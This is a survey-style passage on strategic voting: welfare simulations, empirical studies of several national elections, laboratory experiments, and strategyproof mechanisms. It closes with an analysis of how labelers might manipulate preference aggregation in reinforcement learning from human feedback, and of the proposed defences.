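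Myatt's model predicts that only some voters will switch from their preferred candidate, and that a few will leave the stronger challenger for the weaker one. He gives the 1970 election for a US Senate seat in New York as an example. The conservative James Buckley won with 39% of the vote, while two liberal candidates, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, got 37% and 24%. Partial coordination can still decide many contests. When Myatt applied the model to the British general election of 1997, it suggested that strategic voting had cost the Conservative Party nearly 50 seats.

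The voting rule affects how serious the problem is. Under approval voting, all 60 members of the majority can approve both a and b, which then get 60 votes each. *One Person Many Votes* (2008) studies a model in which the majority agrees on its goals but disagrees about which candidate would serve them better. Approval voting has only one equilibrium in that model, while under plurality and two-round elections the majority risks splitting its vote. But a's supporters may approve only a to help it beat b, and b's supporters may respond by approving only b. If they all do, c wins, as it does under plurality. *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls* (Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues, 1996) reports laboratory elections in which the option that lost every pairwise vote occasionally won under approval voting, plurality and the Borda count.

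### Effects on total welfare

The philosopher Aki Lehtinen tested whether strategic voting does harm by simulating three-candidate elections. In *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting* (2008), 2,001 voters have random utilities and imprecise information about the candidates' support. Lehtinen compared how often the candidate with the highest total utility won when voters were honest and when they cast the ballot with the highest expected utility. Strategic voting raised this rate significantly under plurality, while the rate was high either way under approval voting.

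Strategic voting helps because voters who care more about their second choice beating their last choice are more willing to switch to their second choice. Suppose a voter values their favourite at 1, their second choice at v and their last choice at 0. They think a tie between the second and last choices is three times as likely as a tie between the favourite and either of the others. The expected benefit of voting for the favourite is then proportional to (1 − v) + 1, and the benefit of voting for the second choice is proportional to 3v − (1 − v), so switching is better if v is above 0.6.

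Suppose three candidates, x, y and z, have equal numbers of supporters. Voters who rank x second value it at 0.8, while those who rank y second value it at 0.2 and those who rank z second value it at 0.5. Because information is imprecise, some supporters of each candidate believe their favourite is trailing. Those who rank x second switch to x, and the others do not switch. Candidate x gains votes and loses none, and it also has the highest total utility. Lehtinen calls this effect counterbalancing.

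The same effect can defeat the pairwise majority winner, since strategic voting still favours x when slightly more than half of the voters prefer y to each of its rivals. In Lehtinen's simulations, strategic voting typically raised total utility and made the election of the pairwise majority winner less likely. He argues that total utility is the better standard, because it would be odd to ignore how strongly people feel when this affects how they vote. But he accepts that this standard has limits. If one voter values x at 2 and y at 0.5, while two others value y at 0.5 and x at 0, x has the higher total, yet many people would choose y. He therefore limits how widely utilities can vary between voters.

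Lehtinen found similar results for the Borda count in *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men* (2007). Strategic voting raised the rate at which the candidate with the highest total utility won, except when voters lied for even the smallest expected gain and their rankings revealed little about how strongly they felt. Strategic voting also raised this rate when voters of one type stayed honest.

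Lehtinen then separated the two kinds of strategic vote that Dowding and van Hees distinguish. Moving an acceptable second choice to the top helped in all his simulations. Ranking a second choice last to benefit one's favourite helped only if voters' rankings were closely connected with how strongly they felt.

In most of these simulations, every type of voter is willing to vote strategically. Lehtinen notes that under many rules other than the Borda count, strategic voting can help much less, or even do harm, if some types stay honest. Ianovski and colleagues (2022) found in *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* that a manipulator among honest voters usually lowered total welfare under rules that give points for each place on a ballot. They also describe an earlier model of a primary election in which the result is worst when only party B's voters are strategic and best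 when everyone is, because party A's voters then respond by backing a more moderate candidate. Likewise, in the earlier example with d's 16 supporters, strategic voting did harm only when one side did it.

### What evidence would settle the question

Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether strategic voters are spread evenly across the electorate. Researchers can study this with surveys that ask people for both their preferences and their votes, but they must compare only voters who had something to gain by switching. If supporters of different parties and people with different levels of education take such opportunities equally often, the effects will partly cancel out, and the argument from unequal influence will be much weaker.

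Whether strategic voting does harm also depends on how well voters judge the situation. Lehtinen's results for plurality are less favourable when voters abandon a favourite who seems to be losing even though they barely prefer their second choice to their last. The results are much better when voters switch only if they value the second choice at 0.2 or more and have some idea how strongly others feel. Surveys that measure the strength of preferences can show which assumption is closer to the truth and how often people desert a candidate who could have won.

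A third kind of evidence comes from estimating who would have won if everyone had voted honestly, then checking whether the actual winner had more or less support in pairwise comparisons. Riker's worry would be serious if these two winners often differed and nobody could tell when. Dowding and van Hees acknowledge that manipulation may be very harmful in some cases, but deny that this makes the possibility of manipulation bad in general.

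A perfect survey could show how people would have voted honestly among the candidates who stood, but it would miss the effect of strategic voting on who stands. Some candidates may have stayed out because they expected their supporters to desert them.

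## Whether people vote strategically: elections and experiments

How much strategic voting matters depends on how many people do it and who they are. Both are hard to measure because secret ballots hide voters' preferences and because strategic voters often vote honestly.

### Strategic voters who vote honestly

Under plurality, a strategic voter whose favourite could win votes for that favourite, just as an honest voter does. Suppose 80% of voters would abandon a favourite who had no chance of winning. In a district where 5 of every 100 voters prefer someone other than the two leading candidates, four will vote insincerely. In a district where 30 of every 100 do, 24 will. The second district has six times as many insincere votes per 100 voters, even though voters in both are equally strategic.

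Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, used results from elections to Japan's House of Representatives to separate strategic voters from misaligned votes. In their terms, a strategic voter chooses as though their vote might decide the election, and a misaligned vote is one for anyone other than the voter's favourite. They compared municipalities with similar populations in different districts. If everyone votes honestly, a liberal town should vote the same way in a liberal district as in a conservative one. If many of its voters are strategic, they will abandon a liberal candidate who has no chance in the conservative district.

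Using data from Japanese general elections, Kawai and Watanabe (2013) estimated that between 63.4% and 84.9% of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% of votes were misaligned, meaning cast for someone other than the voter's favourite. The estimates are ranges because strategic voters with the same preferences can settle on different candidates, depending on whom they expect to be in contention. Earlier studies had mostly compared people's stated preferences with their votes and found that 3% to 17% voted for someone other than their favourite. They often called this strategic voting, although they were measuring misaligned voting.

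A few misaligned votes can still change many results. Kawai and Watanabe (2010), an earlier version of the published paper, calculated that if everyone had voted honestly, one party would have won 17 to 40 more of the 175 seats studied and another 20 to 45 fewer. It estimated that 75.3% to 80.3% of voters were strategic. The published range is four times as wide, so the estimate depends heavily on how one models voters' beliefs and preferences.

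### Who takes the opportunity in Britain

Eggers and Vivyan (2019), in *Who votes more strategically?*, compared how often people voted insincerely when it would help them and when it would not. They used surveys of 24,923 voters from the British general elections of 2005, 2010 and 2015, who had rated the parties from 0 to 10. For each constituency, they estimated how likely each pair of parties was to tie for first place, allowing for about as much uncertainty as the best forecasters faced. From the ratings and these probabilities, they calculated whether each voter would do better voting for their favourite party or another.

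Whether a strategic vote is a voter's best choice can depend on how strongly they prefer one party to another. In Colne Valley in 2010, the Conservatives won, and Labour finished narrowly behind the Liberal Democrats. Switching to the Liberal Democrats was the better choice for a Labour supporter who liked them almost as much as Labour, but not for one who disliked them almost as much as the Conservatives.

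In Eggers and Vivyan's study, about a third of the voters could gain by switching to an insincere vote. Of these, 38.7% cast their best insincere vote, compared with 3.5% of the others. Eggers and Vivyan measure strategic voting as the difference between the two rates, about 35 percentage points.

The rate of strategic voting rose steadily with the expected gain from it, reaching about half among the voters with the most to gain. Even these voters could expect to raise their rating of the winner by at most 0.0008 points on the ten-point scale. Few people probably weighed such tiny amounts. A simple habit of voting for the party they liked best among those with a chance of winning locally would produce much the same pattern.

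| Group | Voted insincerely when it helped | Voted insincerely when it did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 32% | 3% |
| 30 to 59 | 39% | 4% |
| 60 and over | 41% | 3% |
| Lowest third by income | 37% | 3% |
| Middle third by income | 37% | 3% |
| Highest third by income | 43% | 4% |

Older and richer voters voted more strategically, though the income gap varied between elections. Education made little difference. Women voted slightly more strategically than men, and people who preferred Labour to the Conservatives voted slightly more strategically than those with the opposite preference.

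The unequal influence that worried Satterthwaite is therefore real in Britain, though modest. Eggers and Vivyan calculated that young voters waste about 3 percentage points more of their votes than old voters do by failing to vote strategically, while the turnout gap between the two groups is about 34 points. Poor voters waste about 2 points more than rich voters, and the turnout gap between them is about 14 points.

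Dowding and van Hees argued that the possibility of strategic voting encourages people to inform themselves. But the gaps by age and income remained when Eggers and Vivyan allowed for differences in information, such as whether voters correctly predicted the local winner. Older people were more likely to think that votes for small parties are wasted, which explained part of the age gap. Young people may also care more about building up a party for later elections, in which case a vote that looks wasted may serve their aims.

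In Canada, a study by the political scientist Peter Loewen found that better educated and richer voters vote more strategically, according to the Munk School's *A new study by Peter Loewen in the Journal of Politics* (2021). In *Affective polarization and strategic voting in Britain*, Down and Han (2024) found that supporters of third parties were more inclined to vote strategically when they felt more differently about the two main local parties. This fits the theory, because such voters have more to gain from influencing which of the two wins.

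### Germany's two votes

German elections let researchers study voters' preferences without asking about them. Each voter casts a list vote for a party and a candidate vote in a local plurality election. The list vote largely determines how many seats each party gets nationally, and most people have no reason to misstate their preference on it. In the candidate vote, people whose favorite cannot win have a reason to vote for someone else.

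Spenkuch (2013), in *On the Extent of Strategic Voting*, compared list votes and candidate votes by precinct at the 2005 and 2009 elections. Suppose a party's list vote is 10 percentage points higher in one precinct than in another in the same district. If all its supporters vote honestly, its candidate's share should also be about 10 points higher. If 35% of them desert a hopeless candidate, it should be only 6.5 points higher. Spenkuch found that about 35% deserted such candidates, and the result held under more than 25 ways of deciding which candidates were hopeless.

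The deserters mostly moved to the candidate of a likely coalition partner, and people deserted more often when they had an acceptable alternative. Both patterns suggest strategic voting, and the data did not support the idea that people simply like voting for winners. If everyone had voted honestly, the result would have changed in about one district in ten, but many of these changes would have cancelled out in the national seat totals.

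List votes do not perfectly record preferences, because parties normally need 5% of them to enter parliament. A supporter of a large party may give a list vote to its small ally to help the ally reach this threshold.

In 2005, a candidate's sudden death delayed the vote in one district until everyone knew the results elsewhere. Because of a flaw in the seat formula, a party could gain a seat by receiving fewer votes, which gave some of its supporters a reason to vote against it. Spenkuch's *Please don't vote for me* estimates that at least 9% of voters in the district acted strategically.

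*Expressive vs. strategic voters* (Spenkuch, 2018) used the German electoral system to test two rival theories, one that people vote as if their vote might be decisive and the other that they get satisfaction from supporting their favourite. Neither theory could explain the main patterns, and voters did not divide neatly into sincere and strategic types. The British results also suggest that there is no neat division, because more people voted strategically as the gain from doing so increased. Estimates of the share of voters who are strategic, including those for Japan, therefore depend partly on the choices voters face.

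### When French voters stay with a third candidate

Voters can also fail to coordinate when coordination would help most of them. In French parliamentary and local elections, if nobody wins outright in the first round, the two leading candidates go through to a second. A third also qualifies if more than 12.5% of registered voters supported them. The second round is a plurality election, and voters already know the first-round results, so voting strategically should be easy.

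*Expressive Voting and Its Cost* (Pons and Tricaud, 2018) compares districts where the third candidate just passed this threshold with those where they just missed it. These districts should otherwise be alike on average. The paper's supplement lists 7,257 races between 1978 and 2015.

In Pons and Tricaud (2017), a working paper on the same design, a third candidate's presence raised the share of registered voters who voted for a candidate by 7.2 percentage points and lowered the combined share of the top two by 6.0 points. So the third candidate attracted about 13% of registered voters. At least 45% of them would otherwise have voted for one of the top two, and the rest would have abstained or spoiled their ballots.

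The candidate politically closest to the third lost most of these votes, even when the first round had shown that the third candidate had almost no chance. Pons and Tricaud found that in 19.2% of races of this kind where the third candidate stood to the left or the right of both leaders, the leader whom the switching voters liked less won because the third candidate ran. The defeated leader was the pairwise majority winner, so a majority of all voters also preferred that leader to the winner. This is the divided majority problem described in the previous section.

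French parties do some of the coordination that voters fail to do. Granzier, Pons and Tricaud (2019) compared candidates who finished just ahead of a rival in the first round with those who finished just behind. The higher-placed candidates were more likely to stay in the race and to win, partly because allied parties agree that the lower-placed candidate should withdraw. Some voters also coordinated, while others seemed to want to back the winner. The same effects appeared in 19 other countries.

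### Whether a second round makes voters honest

Supporters of two-round elections often say that people can vote for their favorite in the first round and compromise in the second. Fujiwara (2011), in *A regression discontinuity test of strategic voting and Duverger's law*, found some support for this in Brazil. Cities with more than 200,000 voters hold a second round for mayor if necessary, and smaller ones hold a single plurality vote. Fujiwara compared cities close to this limit and showed that the single vote leads people to desert third-placed candidates for the top two. The effect was stronger in close elections, and differences in the number of candidates or their parties could not explain it.

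Later evidence casts doubt on whether two-round elections reduce strategic voting. *Is there more strategic voting under plurality or majority runoff?* (2023) used surveys of 74,063 people about 51 presidential elections in 20 countries. It found that people deserted their favourite candidates for strategic reasons at least as often in the first round of a two-round election as under plurality. *Voter Beliefs and Strategic Voting in Two-Round Elections* found that strategic voting in Brazil's 2018 presidential election was about as common as in single-round elections.

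These findings may be compatible. With two rounds, a third-placed candidate may still reach the second, so their supporters have less reason to switch than they would with one round, while supporters of candidates further behind have just as much. Third-placed candidates can therefore keep more votes even if voters are equally willing to desert a preferred candidate who has no chance. The comparison between countries may also reflect other differences between them, which the comparison of Brazilian cities near the limit largely avoids.

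### Ranked ballots

Eggers and Nowacki's calculations suggest that voters usually have less to gain by lying under instant runoff than under plurality. There is less evidence on how people actually vote. Simmons and colleagues ran a survey experiment during a federal senate election and found that ranked ballots may reduce both sincere and strategic voting compared with plurality. With ranked ballots, more voters seemed unsure how to decide whom to support, and their ballots fitted neither pattern.

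Voters who are unsure may follow advice. In Maine's 2022 election, the former congressman Bruce Poliquin suggested that his supporters rank him several times on the same ballot. The extra rankings have no effect under instant runoff, but nearly one in four of his supporters followed the suggestion, according to *Voters followed Bruce Poliquin's suggestion for how to rank their ballots* by FairVote, which campaigns for ranked ballots. FairVote's analysis *Ranked choice voting in New York City's 2025 primaries* also reports that voters followed rankings recommended by local organisations.

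This matters for the theory of coalitions because coordinating thousands of people looks hard if each has to work out what to do, but much easier if a campaign can tell them. The Maine example also shows that people may follow advice that is useless to them.

### What people do in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of unknown preferences because the researchers decide how much each result is worth to each participant. In 2010 the economist Karine Van der Straeten and colleagues reported on elections with five candidates placed along a line. Each participant had a position on the line and earned more money the closer the winner was to it. The groups voted under plurality, approval voting, two-round voting or the single transferable vote.

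Strategic theory predicted individual votes well under plurality and approval voting, but poorly in two-round elections. Under plurality, a voter only has to pick their favourite among the candidates with a chance of winning. In a two-round election, a voter whose favourite is sure to reach the final might instead help a weak opponent get there too, which requires predicting both rounds. The calculation is even harder under the single transferable vote. Van der Straeten and colleagues concluded that people vote strategically when the calculation is easy, and otherwise use a simple rule, such as voting for a candidate who seems to have a chance, or vote honestly.

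The computer scientists Reshef Meir, Kobi Gal and Maor Tal studied plurality elections in online experiments. In one version, a participant saw poll results and then cast a single vote. In another, a small group could keep changing their votes during the election. Participants were paid according to who won. Most voted for their favourite unless another vote would clearly improve their result, in which case they usually switched. Others always voted for their favourite, and some voted for the poll leader without any strategic reason, like the French voters who want to back the winner.

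Experiments with a divided majority show that voting habits can carry over from one election rule to another. *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory* (2019) found that participants concentrated their votes on few candidates to a similar degree under plurality and in two-round elections. They did so even when the second round made honest voting safe for everyone, so some of the coordination was unnecessary. Winter, in *Essays in Theoretical Political Economy*, also studied two-round elections with a divided majority and found that some groups settled on two candidates while others voted honestly.

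Information helps people work out which vote serves them best. In laboratory elections run by Forsythe and colleagues, participants voted strategically more often when they could see polls or the results of earlier votes.

### Misreporting where honesty is best

People who miss chances to gain by misreporting their preferences may also misreport them when it cannot help. The best evidence comes from procedures that match applicants with training places. In applicant-proposing deferred acceptance, each applicant first applies to the programme at the top of their list. Every programme provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants then apply to the next programme on their lists, and a programme may drop someone it had kept for an applicant it prefers. The process ends when nobody has a new application to make.

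Applicants cannot gain by lying about their preferences. Suppose someone prefers programme X to programme Y but doubts that X will take them. If X rejects them, they apply to Y, which compares them with its other applicants just as if they had applied there first. Listing X first therefore does not reduce their chance of a place at Y, while listing Y first could lose them a place at X. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out, because applicants care only about their own place.

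American medical graduates get their hospital training through a version of this procedure. The economist Alex Rees-Jones surveyed students who had just taken part, and 17% said they had not listed programmes in their true order. Some did so for reasons such as their family's wishes, while others were trying to improve their chances. Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek then gave 1,714 medical students a similar matching task with real money at stake. Although these students had recently been through the real procedure, 23% misreported their preferences.

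Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found a case in which applicants' true preferences were known without a survey. Applicants to psychology graduate programmes in Israel could rank the same programme with and without a scholarship. The scholarship had no conditions, and the programmes could not see the lists. Yet about 19% of applicants ranked a place without the scholarship above the same place with it, or listed only the place without it. Presumably many feared that asking for a scholarship would harm their chances of admission.

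Weaker applicants made this mistake more often. Some may have lost nothing, because they would not have won a scholarship anyway. But an applicant who wrongly thinks that asking for less will improve their chances can still lose out under this procedure, and anyone who treats the lists as a record of what applicants want will draw false conclusions.

The same can happen under a strategyproof voting rule. In the earlier example, committee members want to spend 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90. If the group takes the mean, the member who wants 30 gains by reporting 0, which lowers the result from 42 to 36. If the group takes the median, the same report lowers the result from 30 to 20. A member who has learned to exaggerate under the mean and does not understand the median therefore loses the exact result they wanted.

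### Rules whose honesty is obvious

The economist Shengwu Li proposed in 2017 that some truthful procedures are easier to understand than others. He calls a procedure obviously strategyproof if, whenever a person has to choose between an honest action and another, the worst result that can follow from the honest action is at least as good as the best result that can follow from the alternative.

In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, a bidder does best by bidding exactly what the object is worth to them, say 10. But they may bid too much if they compare the worst result of bidding 10, which is winning nothing, with the best result of bidding 12, which is winning the object for almost nothing. To see the mistake, they have to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids.

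Suppose that the price rises steadily and bidders drop out when they choose. At a price of 8, a bidder who values the item at 10 can stay and still leave at 10 without losing anything, so staying is at least as good as leaving. Above 10, staying cannot bring a gain and may bring a loss. The honest strategy of staying until the price reaches 10 is therefore obvious at every point.

Li tested the idea with groups of four participants. In one experiment, they chose among cash prizes in a random order of priority. When they submitted ranked lists and a computer chose for them, 36% of the games ended differently than they would have with honest lists. When they took turns picking a prize, only 7% did. Participants also came closer to the right price in the rising auction than in the sealed one. Both versions of each game are strategyproof, so the difference comes from how easily people could see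 that honesty was best.

Few voting rules meet Li's condition. Suppose three people use majority rule to choose between a and b, and one of them prefers a. An honest vote may still lead to b if the other two choose b, and a vote for b may still lead to a if the other two choose a. Voting one after another does not help, because the first voter faces the same uncertainty. But most people seem to manage an honest vote between two options, so a rule that fails Li's condition may still work well.

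The median rule is not obviously strategyproof either. Sophie Bade and Yannai Gonczarowski showed in 2017 that, for single-peaked preferences, the obviously strategyproof rules that always choose a unanimous favourite are close to dictatorships. One person picks the result, and the others can only prevent a choice that is too extreme.

Random ballot passes if the group draws a voter first and then asks only that person to choose, because that person gets whatever they name. When everyone votes before the draw, an honest voter may end up with their last choice if someone else's ballot is drawn. The probabilities are the same in both cases, but drawing first leaves no record of what the other voters wanted.

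## Training AI on preferences that people may misreport, from 2023

AI companies also combine many people's preferences into one result. A language model first learns to predict text, which does not by itself make its answers helpful or safe. Companies therefore hire people, known as labelers, to compare its answers, and use these comparisons to change how the model behaves. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2023, computer scientists showed that it can work like a voting rule that labelers have a reason to manipulate.

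### From comparisons to scores

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual steps. A labeler reads a prompt and two possible outputs, and picks the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, which gives every output a score. They assume that a randomly chosen labeler prefers output a to output b with probability

e<sup>r(a)</sup> / (e<sup>r(a)</sup> + e<sup>r(b)</sup>),

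where r is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 1 means a 73% chance. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the labelers' actual choices most probable. Finally, the developers train the AI system to produce outputs with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

The formula treats disagreement as noise around one shared opinion. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when labelers really disagree, the fitted scores rank the outputs by Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly drawn pairs, and a model that can give each output any score.

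To see why, suppose the fitted scores predict that an output will win 60% of its comparisons on average, but labelers prefer it in 70%. Raising its score would make the data more probable, so these scores are not the best fit. At the best fit, every output's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. An output with a higher score always has a higher predicted rate, so it also has a higher actual rate, which is its Borda count as a share of the highest possible count.

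Suppose, as in the first section, that three labelers rank the outputs in the order a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. Each labeler judges all three pairs. One of the first three then falsely reports that c is better than b. The table sets c's score to 0 because only the gaps between scores matter.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won, honest answers | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Fitted score, honest answers | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |
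| Comparisons won, one false answer | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Fitted score, one false answer | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |

The false answer gives a the same score as b. Small gaps in score can have large effects, because training raises an output's probability exponentially with its score. Suppose the three outputs are equally likely at first, and training multiplies each one's probability by e<sup>10r</sup>, where r is its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Honest answers lead to a probability of about 5% for a and 95% for b. After the false answer, a and b each get about 50%, which is better for the labeler who likes a best.

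Many developers first replace the labelers' answers on each pair with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that the scores then follow Copeland's rule, which counts pairwise victories. In this example, *a* would win even if everyone were honest. But Copeland's rule has no dictator, so labelers can manipulate it at other profiles.

Honest comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students about college. Most users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The few poorer users need this information badly, but the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no way of fitting scores to comparisons can always rank outputs by their average value to people.

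### When pooled answers give no reason to lie

The labeler in the example gains by answering falsely because training pushes the system towards the output with the highest score. Suppose instead that the system chose between two randomly drawn outputs, picking each with the probability that the fitted scores predict. It would then produce a, b and c with the same probabilities as the Borda lottery described earlier, so the false answer would only make the result worse for the labeler.

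*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves a more general result. It assumes the system faces the same mix of pairs in use as in training, people's values depend in a simple way on known features of the outputs, and each labeler always names the output they prefer. Under these assumptions, training on pooled answers is strategyproof and has the same average effect as asking a random labeler to choose from each pair.

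The last assumption matters because, under the standard formula, people answer partly at random. A labeler who mildly prefers option a might pick it 60% of the time, and could gain influence by picking it every time.

The same paper tests random ballot on data from 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers. The method lost only a limited part of the best possible total welfare, although some people ended up worse off than if the system had chosen at random. In theory, random ballot can lose nearly all of that welfare when a few people care intensely about something the majority mildly opposes.

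### What one strategic labeler can do

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied methods that estimate each labeler's preferences separately before combining them. They model an output's value to a labeler as a weighted sum of the output's features, where each labeler has their own weights. They show that two existing methods are not strategyproof. One picks the output with the highest average value, using cautious estimates, and the other picks the output that is best for the worst-off labeler.

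In their example, output a has features (1/2, 1/2) and output b has (3/4, 0). Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature and has weights (1, 0), while labeler 2 has weights (0, 1). Output a is worth 1/2 to each of them, and b is worth 3/4 to labeler 1 and nothing to labeler 2, so the first method picks a. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature by reporting (1, −1), the reported totals become 1/2 for a and 3/4 for b. The method then picks b, and labeler 1 gets 3/4 instead of 1/2.

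A single labeler can also ruin the result for everyone else. Suppose 100 of 101 labelers value output a at 0.01 each and output b at nothing, while labeler 1 values b at 0.01 and a at nothing. Output b also has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about. Labeler 1 claims to care only about this feature, as strongly as the method allows, which makes b's reported value almost exactly 1, slightly higher than the total for a. The method picks b, and the true total falls from about 1 to 0.01.

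This case requires the other labelers' preferences to be only a hundredth as strong as the method allows. A lower cap on reported weights would reduce the damage, but it would also understate strong preferences that people report honestly.

### The limit on strategyproof training

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with k labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average welfare. Their proof uses labelers who value their favourite output at 1, their second choice at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0. A method that never randomises then acts as a voting rule, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it must have a dictator or be limited to two outputs. If there is a dictator, everyone else may rank the dictator's favourite last and the dictator's second choice first, so that the favourite is worth about 1 in total and the second choice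 almost k. If only two outputs are possible, everyone may value both at almost 0.

An appendix extends the proof to methods that randomise, as language models usually do, but it wrongly assumes that every strategyproof lottery rule is a mixture of dictatorships and rules limited to two options. Gibbard's theorem also allows rules that depend on one voter's ballot in other ways, such as picking a labeler at random and tossing a coin between their top two outputs. In the appendix's example, the labelers all have different favourites but share a second choice that they like almost as much. The coin toss produces this second choice half the time, which gives about half of the best possible total, however many labelers there are.

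The limit itself still holds, because a simpler example works for every method. Suppose each of k labelers values a different output at a tiny amount and all others at 0. The probabilities of these k outputs add up to at most 1, so at least one of them has a probability of 1/k or less. Now raise its supporter's value for it to 1. Its probability cannot change, since otherwise a labeler with one of the two values would gain by reporting the other. The method therefore achieves at most about 1/k of the total value that labelers would get if it always produced that output.

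Random ballot reaches this limit if nobody values any output below 0, because each labeler has a 1/k chance of getting their favourite. A method that never randomises cannot guarantee anything in this example, because it gives some labeler's output a probability of 0.

### A median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by assuming that the system can raise or lower the average level of each feature independently, within fixed bounds. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if its combined weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. Their method estimates every labeler's weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under these medians, assuming the worst case within the margin of error.

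Suppose three labelers give the level of detail in an answer weights of 2, 1 and −1. The median is 1, so the system gives as much detail as possible. The third labeler cannot change this by reporting −100, and the other two already have what they want. Taking separate medians for parks and for libraries gives the same protection. The protection can fail if the features are linked. For example, if more detailed answers are always less cautious, someone who wants detail may gain by pretending to dislike caution.

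If the method knew the weights that labelers report exactly, it would be strategyproof. In practice it has to estimate them from a limited number of noisy comparisons, and an error can turn a positive median into a negative one. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a labeler can then gain at most an amount on the order of

κ√(d/n),

leaving out a logarithmic factor. Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each labeler makes, and κ is larger when the comparisons give less information about the policies the system could adopt. Labelers cannot influence κ, because it depends only on which outputs they see. With four times as many comparisons and the same κ, the maximum gain halves.

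If labelers are honest, the method's average welfare falls short of the best possible by at most on the order of √(d/k) + k√(d/n), where the second term also depends on how informative the comparisons are. The first term comes from using the median instead of the mean, and shrinks as the number of labelers grows. The second comes from estimation errors, and grows with the number of labelers unless each of them makes many more comparisons. With 100 labelers and 15 features, k√(d/n) falls below 1 only if each labeler makes more than 150,000 comparisons. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

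The first term also relies on the median weight being close to the mean, which may not be true. In the Pell Grant example, suppose 80% of labelers give the topic a weight of −1 and 20% give it a weight of 10. The mean is 1.2, but the median is −1, so the method leaves the information out, even with more labelers from the same population.

### Paying or reweighting labelers

Payments are another way to encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes versions of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule for combining several people's reward models, as well as older methods that pay people for honest opinions when nobody can check the answers directly. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Charging labelers for influence would also be strange, since they expect to earn money from the work.

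Employers can instead pay a bonus for correct answers to hidden check questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tested this with 90 people recruited through the research platform Prolific. The check questions were comparisons for which a reward model was more than 99.99% certain of the answer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a similar check for ordinary users. The method shows them outputs from a stronger and a weaker model, and uses their choices to decide how much weight to give their other answers. Such checks can identify careless people, but someone with an agenda can answer the obvious questions correctly and lie about the contested ones.

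Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, adjust each worker's influence over many rounds. For example, a navigation service asks drivers how likely it is that a road is congested, and later learns the truth from road sensors. The service might give full weight to reports within 0.2 of the truth (1 if the road is congested, 0 if not), half weight to reports within 0.5, and none to others. If a driver thinks the chance is 60%, an honest report of 0.6 earns an average weight of 0.3, but exaggerating to 0.8 earns 0.6.

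Their method instead reduces a worker's weight in proportion to the squared error of the report. For this driver, the expected squared error is 0.24 for an honest report and 0.28 for a report of 0.8. An honest report always has the lowest expected error, so workers who want the most weight should be honest.

Over T rounds, the method's total error exceeds that of the most accurate worker by at most an amount on the order of √T, so the average excess per round falls towards zero. The median lacks this property even when workers are honest, because it cannot give an accurate worker more influence than the others. In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one had over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds. When the service could ask only one worker per round, the most accurate worker had only about 80% of the weight after 2,500 rounds. Hao and Duan also trained GPT-2, a small language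 model, to judge whether radio channels were in use, and report that their method outperformed the alternatives.

This approach works only if the service eventually learns the right answer and workers care more about their weight than about the result. Neither condition holds for a labeler who wants a chatbot to favour one side of a political dispute.

### How serious the threat is

A labeler for an AI system is in much the same position as a single voter in a large electorate. Labelers usually judge only a few of the comparisons, may not know how the developers combine the answers, and may not care how the system behaves. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, expect labelers to act strategically once they understand the rule for combining answers.

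Hao and Duan cite evidence that many workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, lied for a different purpose. They made false claims about themselves, such as owning a particular device, to get access to better-paid tasks.

A labeler may have more influence than the size of the workforce suggests. Halpern and colleagues point out that labelers' comparisons cover only a small part of the possible prompts and responses, so the reward model must generalise from them. If only a few labelers judge outputs on some topic, each has a large effect on how the system handles it.

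The danger of strategic answers also depends on why developers ask labelers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Labelers may apply the developers' own judgment to more cases, provide evidence about some fact, or decide on behalf of the public how the system should behave. In the first role, developers can check labelers against their own answers and overrule them. This limits manipulation, but it also gives labelers a reason to report what they think the developers want. Strategic answers matter most in the third role, where developers are supposed to follow the labelers' decisions even if the developers disagree.

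### Answers that are not settled preferences

People can also give misleading answers without acting strategically. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two datasets in which people had rated chatbot outputs or the harmfulness of prompts on a 100-point scale. When the same person rated two very similar items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of 683 pairs in one dataset and 35.7% of 673 pairs in the other. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two similar requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls.

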